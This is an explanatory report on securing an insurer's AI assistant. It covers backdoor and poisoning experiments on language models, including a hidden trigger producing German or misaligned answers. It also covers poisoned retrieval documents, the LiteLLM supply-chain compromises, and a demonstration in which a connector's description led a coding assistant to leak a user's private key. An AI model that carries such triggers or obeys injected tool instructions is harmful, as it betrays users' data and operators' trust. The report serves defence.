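In their main experiment, they told a model to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user named Michael. The lists contained no German words. A fresh copy of the same model fine-tuned on 5,000 of these lists never answered in German. When they added 100,000 clean lists written for other users to the training data, the model gave German answers to 72% of ordinary questions that mentioned Michael and to none that did not. Extra training on the poisoned lists alone did not have this effect.

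Clarke and colleagues suggest an explanation. The number task and the name Michael always appear together in the poisoned examples, so those examples don't establish which of them goes with German. The model tends to link German to the task, which is more prominent, so German does not appear in response to an ordinary question that doesn't involve the task. The clean examples contain the same task without German, so only the name can explain the German.

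They express this in a simple regression model, where L is the share of the behaviour that appears when the trigger is present:

L = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + q × n))

Here p is the number of poisoned examples, n is the number of clean ones, and q measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants a and c represent the model's resistance to linking the behaviour to the task and to the trigger. With a = 50, c = 1,500 and 5,000 poisoned examples, L is about 3% without clean data. It rises to 76% with 100,000 closely matching clean examples, but stays at 3% if the clean examples are unrelated. The formula reproduces the general pattern, although the team chose the constants for illustration.

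The effect also appeared in an image classifier and, more weakly, in a test with harmful behaviour. In that test, the team trained a model on examples of cheating on a scoring rule, all under a system prompt that asked it to cheat. When the model was trained only on those examples, up to 6.7% of its answers under that prompt were harmful or otherwise misaligned, compared with 15.7% when 80% of the examples were clean.

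This evidence comes from two small language models and one small image classifier, and nearly all the language experiments trained only a small set of added weights. Other studies have found that clean data weakens poison or makes no difference. The result still matters to a company that mixes data from several suppliers, because one supplier's examples may share a header or template that could act as a trigger. The insurer should test the model trained on the full mixture, using prompts that contain each supplier's distinctive features. It could also remove those features before training. The German effect vanished in all nine settings where Clarke and colleagues removed the names, but they have not tested this as a defence against a real attacker.

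### Poisoned documents in a search index

An attacker can also change an assistant's answers without modifying the model, by adding false documents to the sources a RAG system retrieves from. Unlike prompt injection, this attack doesn't require the documents to contain instructions. For example, a page falsely stating that an insurer's policies cover flood damage in basements could lead the insurer's assistant to repeat the claim.

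*Trust Mechanisms for Offline Generative AI at the Edge* (Feretzakis and Papaspyridis, 2026) measured the effect of poisoned documents on a small model running on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer. The documents came in a signed package, and the researchers acted as a publisher who signs a poisoned one. They picked 30 questions the model had answered correctly and added 150 false passages to the original 950. Correct answers fell from 30 to zero. The model gave the attacker's answer to 14 questions, declined to answer 15 and gave another wrong answer to the last.

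The automatic checks barely helped. One rejected passages that did not resemble the question closely enough, but the false passages repeated the question's wording and scored well above the minimum. Others compared the answer with the retrieved text, but they blocked only one of the 14 false answers because the false passages supported the other 13.

The attack was large and fairly crude, since the false passages made up about 14% of the new collection. The experiment does not show how few false passages would have been enough. The researchers' company sells software in this area.

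The insurer's document store includes letters written by claimants, which should never be the source for an answer about what a policy covers. The insurer can enforce this by keeping policy wordings in a separate index that only a few employees can change, and by having the application search only that index for coverage questions. Poisoned documents are easier to remove than a backdoor in a model, because the insurer can delete a passage and its index entry without retraining the model.

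### What each check can establish

No single check covers all these problems. The table shows what each one can do when it works as intended.

| Check | Malicious code in the package | Re-registered name | Backdoor in the weights | Poisoned documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File scan | Finds known patterns | Only if the new files match known patterns | No | No |
| Safetensors format | Removes code from the weight file only | No | No | Does not apply |
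| Pinned version or private copy | Blocks later changes | Yes | Blocks later changes | Blocks later changes |
| Publisher's signature | Reveals changes after signing | Yes, if the customer requires the original publisher's key | Reveals changes after signing | Reveals changes after signing |
| Bill of materials | Helps find affected systems | Helps find affected systems | Helps find affected systems | Helps if it lists the documents |
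| Behavioural tests | Rarely | Sometimes | Only if a test contains the trigger | Only for questions with known answers |

Scanning takes little effort and catches copies of known attacks, but a clean result is weak evidence of safety. A scanner detects patterns its makers anticipated, and it may not examine every part of a package. Antivirus software and pickle scanners raised no alert about Düzgün's five models. False alarms are also a problem because malicious models are so rare. A scanner that wrongly flagged one repository in 10,000 would produce about 327 false alarms across Hugging Face, compared with those five real cases.

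Pinning means requesting one exact version of a model instead of the latest. Hugging Face identifies each version by an identifier calculated from its contents, so if a stranger takes over a name, they can't supply different files under the old identifier, and the download fails instead. Someone who had pinned a Mir2k model on 25 November would also have kept the clean template, but the file would still have contained the hidden program. The insurer can avoid failed downloads by keeping its own copy of the version it has checked. A pinned version doesn't receive security fixes, so someone has to review it from time to time.

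A signature adds evidence about who published the files. In model signing, the publisher calculates a short fingerprint, or hash, for each file and signs the list of hashes with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the files have not changed since. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) supports model signing with a specification. Signing would help if an intruder altered models on the hosting site. Intruders broke into Hugging Face's internal systems in July 2026, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026), though the company said it had seen no evidence of tampering with public models.

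A signature proves who published a file, not that the model is harmless. A publisher whose training data was poisoned would sign the backdoored model in good faith. An attacker can also sign a malicious model with their own key, so the customer has to decide in advance whose key to accept.

A customer should also refuse some files that have valid signatures. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis tried nine attacks on their document packages, and six got through when the system checked only signatures and hashes, including an outdated package and one signed with a withdrawn key. The system rejected all nine when it also checked version numbers, expiry dates, withdrawn keys and compatibility. The full set of checks took less than five milliseconds on the Raspberry Pi.

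A bill of materials lists the components of a system, such as the model, its version, its hashes and the datasets used to tune it. It helps a company find out quickly whether an attack affects it, though it does not stop the attack. The hashes can identify a file even if it has been renamed. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* that Hugging Face had disabled all five of Düzgün's models by 29 November, but a file with the same hash was still available under a different name on Ollama, another distribution service. A company that searched its records only for the Hugging Face names would have missed that copy.

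*S3C2 Summit 2025-09* (Rahman, Acar and colleagues, 2026) summarises a meeting of ten practitioners from eight companies. The practitioners wanted to track models, datasets and fine-tuning in the same way as other software components, but they already struggled with the volume of bills of materials for ordinary software. A bill of materials can also list a dataset without showing that 250 of its documents are poisoned.

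Behavioural tests are the only check in the table that examines what the weights do. They are good at finding ordinary faults and large changes between versions, but they cannot rule out a backdoor whose trigger the tester does not know. A phrase similar to the trigger may set off part of the behaviour, but not reliably. In one of Clarke and colleagues' experiments, a system prompt that resembled the trigger produced misaligned answers in about 10% of cases, while in Souly and colleagues' experiments, similar phrases mostly had no effect.

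Since every check can fail, the insurer should first load a new model on an isolated machine that has no passwords and no internet access. Participants in the meeting that Rahman and colleagues describe thought cutting off the network during software builds was more reliable than judging components by reputation. Isolation would have stopped the code JFrog found from sending anything out. Once the model is in use, the damage malicious code can do depends mainly on what the model's service account can reach.

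### Models the customer cannot inspect

With a managed model service, the provider loads the files on its own machines, so the insurer's servers are not directly exposed to pickle files or custom loading code. But the insurer cannot scan the files, calculate their hashes or check a signature itself, so it has to rely on what the provider says about them.

According to Rahman and colleagues, companies often choose outside models based on supplier agreements and internal checks, and also consider where data is stored and whether their lawyers approve. These are sensible criteria for privacy and compliance, but they are little help in detecting a backdoor in a model.

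The insurer can still find out who made the model and whether the provider got it directly from the maker or from a public site such as Hugging Face. A public site is riskier because, as Unit 42 found, the catalogue entry may depend on an account that no longer exists. The insurer can also ask whether the provider stores its own fixed copy and checks the maker's signature, and how much notice it gives before changing a version. It can put the answers in the contract. The prompt log records which model handled each request, so the insurer can confirm that the application calls the approved version.

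The insurer can also run its own tests through the service by asking the model the same few hundred claims questions every week. A noticeable change in the answers could mean that the model has been replaced or updated. Answers vary a little even when the model stays the same, because models choose their words partly at random, so the insurer needs several early runs for comparison. These tests would miss a backdoor that was there from the start, because the answers would look normal every week.

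Lee lists no run-time defence against poisoned training data or weights, because both are fixed before deployment. The insurer still controls what the application does with the model's answers. If the application requires a person to approve every payment, a backdoored model can recommend paying a false claim but can't make the payment.

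## Compromised software between the application and the model

The insurer's assistant also depends on the software around the model. This includes the gateway, client libraries (ready-made code for calling a provider's API) and connectors, which link the model to tools such as email. Build tools assemble, test and publish this software.

Attackers target these components because each can reach credentials for other systems. A gateway holds keys for every model provider a company uses, and it often runs under a cloud role with much broader access. This concentration of keys makes gateways valuable to attackers, according to Trend Micro's *Your AI Gateway Was a Backdoor*.

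A client library runs inside the application, so malicious code in it can read whatever the application can. In May 2026, researchers at Aikido Security found that attackers had published malicious versions of more than 170 packages, including the Python library of the model maker Mistral AI. LiteLLM's *Security Update* on that attack explains that LiteLLM, a popular open-source gateway, was unaffected because it calls Mistral's API directly instead of loading the library.

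Build tools may be the best target, because they can hold the credentials for publishing new versions to every customer. In 2026, attackers exploited this twice to put malicious versions of LiteLLM on the Python Package Index (PyPI), the public site from which programmers install Python libraries.

### March: a security scanner leaks the publishing credentials

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 March | Attackers publish a malicious version of Trivy, a free security scanner |
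| 19 to 24 March | LiteLLM's build system runs the malicious scanner, which copies LiteLLM's publishing credentials |
| 24 March, 10:39 | The attackers upload LiteLLM 1.82.7 to PyPI, and 1.82.8 soon after |
| About 11:20 | PyPI blocks both versions, by LiteLLM's account |
| By 16:00 | PyPI deletes them |

Trivy checks software for known flaws, and many projects run it automatically on every build. BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* attributes both attacks to a criminal group called TeamPCP. The group used a stolen service account to publish the malicious scanner. It also changed 75 of the 76 version labels on the component that runs Trivy on GitHub, the site where LiteLLM and many other projects keep their code. Projects that used one of those labels to get an old, trusted version therefore received the new malicious one.

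In *Security Townhall Updates*, LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), name three causes on the company's side. Every build step shared one environment, the publishing credentials were stored there as permanent values, and the build didn't specify which version of the Trivy scanner to run. Trivy didn't need the publishing credentials but could read them.

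The attackers then skipped LiteLLM's build process and uploaded their own versions straight to PyPI. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), version 1.82.7 had malicious code hidden in the gateway server. Version 1.82.8 added a file that Python runs every time it starts, even for programs that don't use LiteLLM. The malware collected cloud keys, database passwords and other secrets, and sent them to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's.

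The malware was discovered because of a bug. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* reports that the malware's startup file launched another copy of Python, which ran the file again, and so on until a user's machine ran out of memory. The user investigated and published what he found. Without the bug, the malicious versions might have stayed online much longer.

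### October: an old key opens the official release process

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 May | LiteLLM accidentally publishes a master key, removes the file, but does not revoke the key |
| 10 October | An attacker uses the key to enter LiteLLM's agent platform and steals a GitHub token with owner's rights, then two engineers' tokens |
| 21 October, 10:08 to 11:08 | The attacker overrides GitHub protections and points the release process at a lookalike code repository |
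| 11:40 | LiteLLM 1.107.0 appears on PyPI, followed at 11:46 by container images |
| 12:06 | A researcher at the security company Upwind reports the attack |
| 13:23 | PyPI blocks the version |
| 14:20 | LiteLLM finishes removing or replacing the container images |
| About 16:10 | The attacker is testing stolen AWS credentials |

The timeline combines LiteLLM's own investigation, *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026), with times from The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026). The last row is an estimate from Wiz, a cloud security company owned by Google, reported in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026).

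LiteLLM noticed the leaked key quickly and put it on a list for revocation, but nobody revoked it, and it still worked 136 days later. The key gave access to an experimental platform where AI agents proposed changes to LiteLLM's code. Proposing a change requires few permissions, but the platform's GitHub token had all the rights of the organisation's owner. GitHub usually makes an owner sign in again before a sensitive action, but this type of token skipped that check.

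The attacker first tried to change the release process through an ordinary proposal. That failed because few people could approve such changes, so the attacker used the owner's token to override the restriction. Releases also normally needed approval from an account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. LiteLLM had relaxed this rule the same week to publish fixes faster, so any two engineers could release a version. The attacker had two engineers' tokens, and used one to start the release and the other to approve it. Jensen and Wang point out that the attacker could have removed the rule anyway with the owner's token.

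Microsoft's *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise* (Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the malware in 1.107.0 also ran whenever Python started. It took the provider keys stored in LiteLLM along with other credentials, according to Endor Labs' *LiteLLM 1.107.0 Compromised*. The attacker tested the stolen AWS credentials to see which AI models they gave access to, which is how a thief prepares to resell model access. Inside LiteLLM's own systems, the attacker also looked mostly for keys to model providers.

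LiteLLM learned of the attack shortly before 13:00, almost an hour after the researcher's report and before 6 a.m. in California. Removing the container images took longer because staff had to wake the people with access. The attacker was testing AWS credentials at about 9:10 a.m. California time, so a customer there who dealt with the alert on arriving at work may already have been too late.

### Counting the victims

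Published counts for March range from tens of thousands to hundreds of thousands, partly because they count different things.

| Count for March | Source |
|---|---|
| 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes | CryptoSlate's *Hackers sneak crypto wallet-stealing code into a popular AI tool* |
| "Hundreds of thousands of systems" may have downloaded it | G DATA's *LiteLLM in the crosshairs* (2026) |
| Over 2,500 organisations and 434,000 software pipelines | OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026) |

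The download figure is plausible. Sonatype's *Compromised litellm PyPI Package Delivers Multi-Stage Credential Stealer* puts LiteLLM's normal traffic at three million downloads a day, or about 96,000 in 46 minutes. If half of those downloads had specified an older version, the other half, about 48,000, would have been malicious.

The pipeline figure is harder to explain. A pipeline is an automated sequence of build steps, and 47,000 downloads can't directly infect 434,000 of them. Even if people had kept downloading at the same rate until 16:00, the total would have been about 328,000. Sonatype's estimate that the versions were online for at least two hours, not 40 minutes, doesn't account for the difference either. Companies often keep local copies of packages, so one download can supply many builds. The figure may also include pipelines that a stolen credential gave access to, whether or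 not they were infected. The OECD's summary is AI-generated and does not settle the question.

The 2,500 organisations are best understood as possible victims, because Ofonagoro (2026), in *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations*, says only that the malicious versions "may have exposed" their credentials. Otto (2026), in *Two alleged TeamPCP members arrested and charged*, puts the organisations compromised in TeamPCP's entire campaign at more than 1,000. The two counts appear to define victims differently, since the total for the campaign could not otherwise be smaller than the count for LiteLLM alone. Some of the harm was real, since TechRadar's *Massive supply-chain attack sees terabytes of data* reported in August that stolen data had appeared online.

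Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads for October. These may represent fewer users than the "tens of thousands" reported in Martin's article, because one company's build system may download a package hundreds of times. Many downloads may have gone to test machines with nothing worth stealing, but a single download onto a busy gateway could expose the keys of every application behind it. As of 26 October, no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach.

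Australian police charged two men, aged 21 and 23, on 26 August as alleged members of TeamPCP. *Australia charges two men for TeamPCP supply-chain hacking spree* (Martin, 2026) reports 14 offences between them. According to *Two Alleged ‘TeamPCP’ Hackers Arrested in Australia* (Krebs, 2026), the group repeatedly hid malware in a programming tool, stole the credentials of developers who used it, and published malicious versions of those developers' own tools. The compromise spread from Trivy to LiteLLM in this way. The October attack came eight weeks after the arrests, and LiteLLM has not identified the attacker.

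### Attacks on gateways already in use

An attacker can also break into a gateway that a company has left open to the internet. Gund and Maniath (2026), in *When AI infrastructure becomes the target*, describe such attacks for Microsoft, in which intruders exploited LiteLLM gateways, harvested credentials, set up ways to keep their access and mined cryptocurrency on the victims' machines. The mining suggests that some intruders valued a gateway's computing power as much as its keys.

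*Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) reports that Wiz scanned roughly 3,000 LiteLLM gateways on the public internet and found that 9.6% of them, about 290, either accepted a default master key or required no login. The scan could not reach gateways on private networks, so the percentage does not apply to them.

LiteLLM lets administrators add their own code to check prompts and answers for safety. Wiz found that someone with the master key could use this feature to run any program with full control of the server, and then steal the credentials of the server's cloud role. A default key on one gateway could therefore give an intruder access to the whole cloud account. A separate flaw let anyone open a session with LiteLLM's connector service by presenting a made-up token, and Wiz confirmed it on hundreds of gateways.

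Criminals have started to automate the search for provider keys. Application Security Standards' *AI Agents Target LiteLLM and Dify for API Keys* reports that Amazon's decoy servers recorded attackers using an AI-driven testing tool to look for these keys in exposed AI applications. The records show attempts but do not confirm any thefts.

### Connectors whose descriptions steer the model

Each connector's text description goes into the prompt with the other tool descriptions, so a connector's malicious author can put instructions to the model in the description and leave its code clean.

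The security company Invariant Labs demonstrated this in April 2025 with a connector presented as a tool for adding two numbers. Its description also contained instructions for the model to read the user's private login key and pass it along as an extra input. The coding assistant Cursor followed them. The user saw a request to add two numbers, but the approval screen did not show the full input. The demonstration proves that the method works, but it is not evidence that criminals use it.

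A connector that looks up postcodes could harm the insurer in the same way. If its description contained an instruction to include the claimant's medical details in every lookup, the model might send them to the connector's owner. A code scanner would find nothing, because the instruction is ordinary English. The model also reads the descriptions of all available connectors together, so a bad description can affect how it uses the others, such as the one that sends email.

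Attackers target connectors. eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* (2026) reports that Wiz's decoys recorded credential theft, attempts to run commands, and prompt injection against servers for MCP, the common standard for connectors. Connectors also have conventional software flaws. In April 2026, OX Security warned that Anthropic's MCP software kit would run any command passed to one of its functions. LiteLLM used that kit but says an attacker would have needed a valid key to exploit the flaw there.

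The insurer should review a connector's description as carefully as its own system prompt. It should also store the approved text and block the connector if the text changes, because the owner of a remote connector can rewrite the description at any time without the insurer installing anything.

### Which controls would have worked

The table applies seven common controls to the two LiteLLM attacks. Some are for LiteLLM to adopt and others for its customers.

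| Control | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| **Pinned versions at LiteLLM** | Would have kept out the malicious scanner, if pinned by content | No effect |
| **Pinned versions at customers** | Would have kept out the malware | Would have kept out the malware |
| **One-day delay before customers update** | Would have kept out the malware | Would have kept out the malware |
| **Isolated build steps at LiteLLM** | Would have hidden the publishing credentials from the scanner | No effect |
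| **Trusted publishing at LiteLLM** | Would have blocked the upload | No effect |
| **Complete key revocation at LiteLLM** | No effect, because LiteLLM did not know of the theft | Would have closed the attacker's way in |
| **Separate keys for each customer application** | Would have limited the loss | Would have limited the loss, but less on a shared gateway |

Pinning has worked best so far. In March, customers who used LiteLLM's official container image were safe because it specified exact versions of its components. But a pin has to refer to a component's contents, because the attackers had moved Trivy's version labels and a pin to a label would have failed. In October, general container labels such as "latest" also pointed to the malicious release, so customers who followed one could have received it without choosing to upgrade.

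A company also has to pin the packages it uses indirectly. CryptoSlate reports that 2,337 packages on PyPI depended on LiteLLM and that 88% of them allowed the malicious March versions to be installed. The insurer could have installed one of these packages without knowing that it would also install LiteLLM.

Pinned software, like a pinned model, misses security fixes. After the March attack, LiteLLM told customers that version 1.82.6 was safe, and that version contained no malware. But LiteLLM later disclosed an SQL injection flaw in the code that checks API keys, which affected every version from 1.81.16 to 1.83.6. A customer who pinned 1.82.6 to avoid the malware and never updated would have remained exposed to this flaw.

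Delaying updates by a day would have kept out the malicious versions both times, because PyPI removed them within hours. But a delay only helps if someone else discovers the problem first. In October a researcher reported it within half an hour, while in March it was discovered largely because of the bug in the malware. Delays also postpone security fixes, so the insurer needs a quick way to approve urgent ones.

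Isolating build steps gives each step only the credentials it needs. In March this would have kept the publishing credentials away from the scanner. Trusted publishing goes further by removing permanent credentials. PyPI accepts a release only from a build process the project has named, which receives a short-lived credential. The attackers in March uploaded from elsewhere with stolen credentials, so PyPI would have rejected the uploads if LiteLLM had used trusted publishing and revoked its old credentials.

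None of this would have helped in October. Dholakia and Jaffer's *April Townhall Updates* had told customers that LiteLLM had begun isolating its build steps, but the attacker had the owner's rights and could rewrite the release process itself. LiteLLM said its pipeline "built, signed and published" the malicious version. Customers who checked the signature would have found it valid. Signed models from a compromised publisher have the same weakness.

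Two simple measures would have stopped the October attack much earlier. The first was revoking the leaked key in May. Deleting the file was not enough, because anyone could have copied the key before then. The second was giving the agent platform its own GitHub account that could only propose changes. The attacker would still have got in, but could not have used that account's token to alter the release process.

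Customers who install a malicious package need to replace every credential the affected machine could read, because removing the package does not cancel a key that a thief has already copied. A list of which keys each machine holds, made before any attack, would save hours, which matters because the thief may start testing stolen keys the same day.

Separate keys limit the interruption and cost of a theft, as they do in LLMjacking, but they do not prevent an infection. If one gateway holds all the keys, malware on it can steal them all. The insurer would need separate gateways for its most sensitive applications to limit how many keys one infection could expose.

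### What is specific to AI

Most of what happened to LiteLLM was ordinary software supply chain risk. TeamPCP put malicious code into hundreds of open-source tools, and the permanent credentials, movable labels and unrevoked key would have been just as dangerous in a project unrelated to AI. LiteLLM had planned or adopted several conventional controls before October.

A stolen provider key is easier to sell than a database password because it gives immediate access to a service that many people want cheaply, whereas a thief with a password still has to find valuable data and a buyer. That may be why the October attacker looked for model access first, both inside LiteLLM and in customers' AWS accounts.

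Instructions hidden in a connector's description are also specific to AI, as is the gateway's ability to change what the model is told. An intruder in the gateway could add a sentence to the insurer's system prompt in transit without changing the developers' copy. To detect this, the insurer could have the application record a hash of each prompt before sending it, then compare a sample with hashes of the same prompts in Bedrock's log. The gateway may make legitimate changes to the format, so the hashes should cover only the text of the messages and tool descriptions.

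## Models and agents with more permissions than they need

An attacker who compromises a gateway, a connector or a model can use only the permissions that component holds, so over-privilege largely determines how much damage the attack does. Excess permissions can also let a model delete a record by mistake. OWASP ranks the wider problem, excessive agency, third on its 2026 list.

The standard remedy for excess permissions comes from two design principles in Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. Least privilege means that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Complete mediation means that the system checks every access to every object. Both principles cover programs as well as people, so they apply to a model without any change.

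### A compiler that overwrote the billing records

A program can also do harm with permissions it needs. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an accident about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers ran a compiler, a program that translates code, and could name a file to receive its debugging output. Tymshare let the compiler write to any file in its own directory so that it could record usage statistics there, but the directory also held the company's billing records. A customer named the billing file as the one to receive the debugging output, and the compiler overwrote the records.

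The compiler had authority from two sources, its own licence and the customer's request, and had no way to specify to the operating system which one it was using. Hardy points out that the code was correct until Tymshare added the licence.

The insurer's assistant has the same fault if it looks up claims under its own service account, because the database then can't check which claims the handler using it may read. Prompt injection makes this worse. A claimant's letter can influence which claim number the model writes, even though the letter carries no authority.

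Hardy's solution was the capability, which Saltzer and Schroeder define as an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder may use a particular object. A customer would give the compiler a ticket for the debugging file instead of a file name, and a customer without a ticket for the billing file couldn't pass that file to the compiler. Similarly, when a handler opens a claim, the insurer's application can tie the lookup tool to that claim before the model runs. The model then requests "the current claim" and can't specify a different number, whatever instructions the letter contains. Questions that span many claims, such as whether one repair firm keeps appearing, need a separate tool with its own limits.

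### Why permissions accumulate

Developers tend to grant an assistant every permission that any request might need, because nobody can list in advance what 18,000 different requests a month will require. They can write such a list for an ordinary program, which does a fixed set of things. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) gives the example of a GitHub agent that only has to summarise one bug report. One common type of access token gives it roughly 40 tools, including 16 that can change things, and they work on all the repositories open to its user.

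Cloud providers also want a customer's first deployment to work. The documentation for AWS's agent toolkit presents automatic role creation as "Instant Setup", with one command that creates everything the agent needs. AWS also offers ready-made sets of permissions, called managed policies, because writing a narrow policy takes time and expertise. AWS sometimes adds permissions to a managed policy when it launches a feature, and every role that uses the policy receives them without the customer doing anything. AWS does not remove permissions from managed policies, because that could break customers' software.

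A developer trying out an idea on test data has little reason to spend a day on access rules. If the trial succeeds, the code often goes into production with its original permissions. Orca Security, which sells cloud security software, says teams frequently attach a broad policy during development and never narrow it, but it doesn't say how many teams do this.

A shared service account adds to the problem because it needs the combined permissions of everyone it serves. The insurer's injury team reads medical reports and its finance team reads bank details, so the assistant's account can read both, no matter who is asking. The account gains more permissions with each new team that adopts the assistant, and those permissions apply to requests from every team.

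### When user, assistant and task must all agree

An action should go ahead only if the user, the agent and the task all permit it. Let U be the actions open to the person asking, A the actions open to the assistant, and T the actions this request needs. Then:

Allowed actions = U ∩ A ∩ T

The symbol ∩ means that an action must belong to all three sets. Suppose the insurer lets its assistant read any claim and send email, but not make payments.

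| Request | Action the model attempts | User | Assistant | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A handler asks whether a burst-pipe claim is covered | Read that claim | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| The same request | Read another of her claims | Yes | Yes | No | Blocked |
| A trainee asks for a summary of an injury claim | Read the medical report | No | Yes | Yes | Blocked |
| A manager asks it to pay an approved invoice | Make the payment | Yes | No | Yes | Blocked |
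| A handler asks it to send the claimant a list of missing documents | Email an address found in an uploaded letter | Yes | Yes | No | Blocked |

Each set blocks something that the other two would allow. The task set gives the most protection against prompt injection. The handler may read all her claims and email anyone, so a check on her permissions alone would not stop an injected instruction to do either. But the rule cannot check whether a permitted action is correct, so all three sets would allow an email that wrongly tells the claimant that the policy excludes burst pipes.

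Software outside the model has to enforce the rule. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) summarises this as "Context informs; grants authorize". A retrieved letter can influence what the model proposes but should never change what it is permitted to do.

The task set is the hardest to define. OAuth divides the rights a user delegates into scopes, such as permission to read files. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that a scope does not specify the purpose of the task, which documents it concerns, who may receive them or when the permission should end. For common requests, the insurer can provide buttons with fixed permissions. "Check coverage" could allow reading one claim and the policy wordings, and "Request documents" could allow one email to the address on the claim. For free-form requests, the insurer needs a system that works out the necessary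 permissions from the text.

*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) tested such a system. It resembles the rule above, but its three checks are what the employee's department may use, what the task needs, and which combinations company policy forbids. A small language model reads the task description and predicts which of 15 permissions the task needs. Noyan weighted the permissions by risk and compared each arrangement with an agent that holds all 15. Department limits alone removed 27.9% of the weighted access, and adding task limits raised this to 84.4%. The policy rules added no measurable benefit.

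But 21% of tasks lost at least one permission they needed, more than twice the limit Noyan had set in advance for practical use. The 84.4% also includes permissions that the system removed by mistake. When Claude Haiku 4.5 predicted the permissions instead, only 11% of tasks lost one they needed, but more unnecessary access remained. If each of the insurer's 18,000 monthly prompts were a task, the small model would interrupt about 3,800 of them and Haiku about 2,000. These rates may not hold at a real company, because the 600 tasks came from an imaginary one and the comparison of the two models used only 100 of them.

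An attacker may also be able to manipulate the predictor, because it reads text. Noyan warns that the predictor will grant too many permissions if somebody tampers with the task description. The insurer should therefore run the predictor on the handler's request alone, before the application retrieves any documents.

Permissions can also widen when one agent passes work to another. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* calls this "authority drift", meaning that by the time a request reaches a tool, the permission may be broader, last longer or be harder to trace than what the user granted. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes that an agent should pass on only the authority that the delegated task requires. If the claims assistant asked another agent to translate one letter, that agent would get the letter but no access to the claim.

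### The blast radius of one compromised job

The blast radius is everything an attacker can reach after compromising one component. Suppose the insurer runs a nightly job on SageMaker, AWS's service for building and running machine-learning models. The job reads the policy wordings and prepares the assistant's search index, and one of the software libraries it uses contains malicious code.

The quickest way to set up this job is to attach the managed policy AmazonSageMakerJobFullAccess, which, according to AWS, lets a job read, write and list storage buckets in the same account. The narrow alternative allows these operations only in the folder that holds the policy wordings. The file counts below are illustrative.

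| Stored data | Files reachable under the broad policy | Files reachable under the narrow policy |
|---|---|---|
| Policy wordings | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Claimants' letters and repair estimates | 1,200,000 | 0 |
| Prompt log | 600,000 | 0 |
| Backups of the claims database | 300 | 0 |
| Total | 1,804,300 | 4,000 |

The narrow policy exposes about 0.2% as many files. Since both policies allow the same operations, the whole reduction comes from naming the folder.

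The operations the job is allowed to perform also matter for the files it can still access. With write access, the malicious code could overwrite policy wordings, and the assistant would then quote false ones to the handlers. If the job saves its index in a different folder, it only needs permission to list and read the wordings. The code could then still copy them, but this would do little harm because the insurer gives them to customers anyway.

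A file count can badly understate the danger, because the 300 backups may contain every claim the insurer has ever handled and could be worth more to a thief than all the letters. Write access can also extend an attack beyond storage, because other cloud services load scripts and templates from storage buckets. Aqua Security's *Shadow Roles* explains that an attacker can alter a template and wait for an administrator to deploy it, which may give the attacker administrator rights over the whole account.

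### Default roles at Google and Amazon

Researchers have repeatedly found that cloud AI services give agents and jobs broad permissions by default. Many of these cases involve a service agent, an account that Google creates and manages so that its service can work in a customer's project. Code on a cloud machine can normally get the credentials of the machine's attached identity from the platform, so anyone who can run code there can act as that identity.

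In 2024, Unit 42's *ModeLeak* described how a user with permission to create a training job on Vertex AI could run their own code in the job as a service agent with far more access than the user had. A separate flaw let a malicious model copy other models in the same project, including ones the customer had fine-tuned. Google fixed both flaws, but researchers have since found other ways to get similar access.

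Shparaga and Hasson (2026), in *Double Agent*, reported two of these routes for the security company XM Cyber. One began with permission to update an existing agent, which let the researchers add code to one of its tools. The other worked in projects that used Ray, open-source software for spreading work across many machines. It began with Vertex AI's Viewer role, which is meant to be read-only, but Google's console offered viewers a command line with full control of the main machine. Shparaga and Hasson call both attacks confused deputies, but the comparison is loose because Hardy's compiler misused its own authority on a customer's behalf, while these attackers take the service agent's credentials and use them directly.

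In *Double Agents*, published in March 2026, Unit 42 reports deploying its own malicious agent and extracting the agent's default credentials. The credentials gave access to every storage bucket in the customer's project and to some restricted software in Google's own project. The agent's tokens also had scopes for Gmail, Calendar and Drive, but using those scopes would have required further permissions that Google does not grant by default.

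In 2025, Aqua Security found that AWS SageMaker's quick setup created a role with access to every storage bucket in the account. When the researchers loaded a malicious Hugging Face model, its code added a backdoor to scripts belonging to Glue, AWS's data-processing service. Leaving the trust_remote_code setting off did not prevent this, because SageMaker runs the model's loading script itself.

In April 2026, Unit 42 examined the starter toolkit for AgentCore, AWS's service for running agents. The toolkit gave each agent a role whose permissions covered all the other agents in the account. An attacker needs a hard-to-guess identifier to read another agent's memory, which holds its conversations with users. But the same role let the attacker download the other agents' software, where Unit 42 found the identifier.

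| Case | Starting access | Reach | Provider's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vertex AI training jobs, 2024 | Permission to create a job | All stored files and database tables in the project | Google fixed the flaw |
| Vertex AI agents, January 2026 | Permission to update an agent | Chat sessions, agents' memories and stored files | Google called it "working as intended" and passed the report to its product team |
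| Ray on Vertex AI, January 2026 | The read-only Viewer role | The main machine, plus reading and writing stored files and databases | As above |
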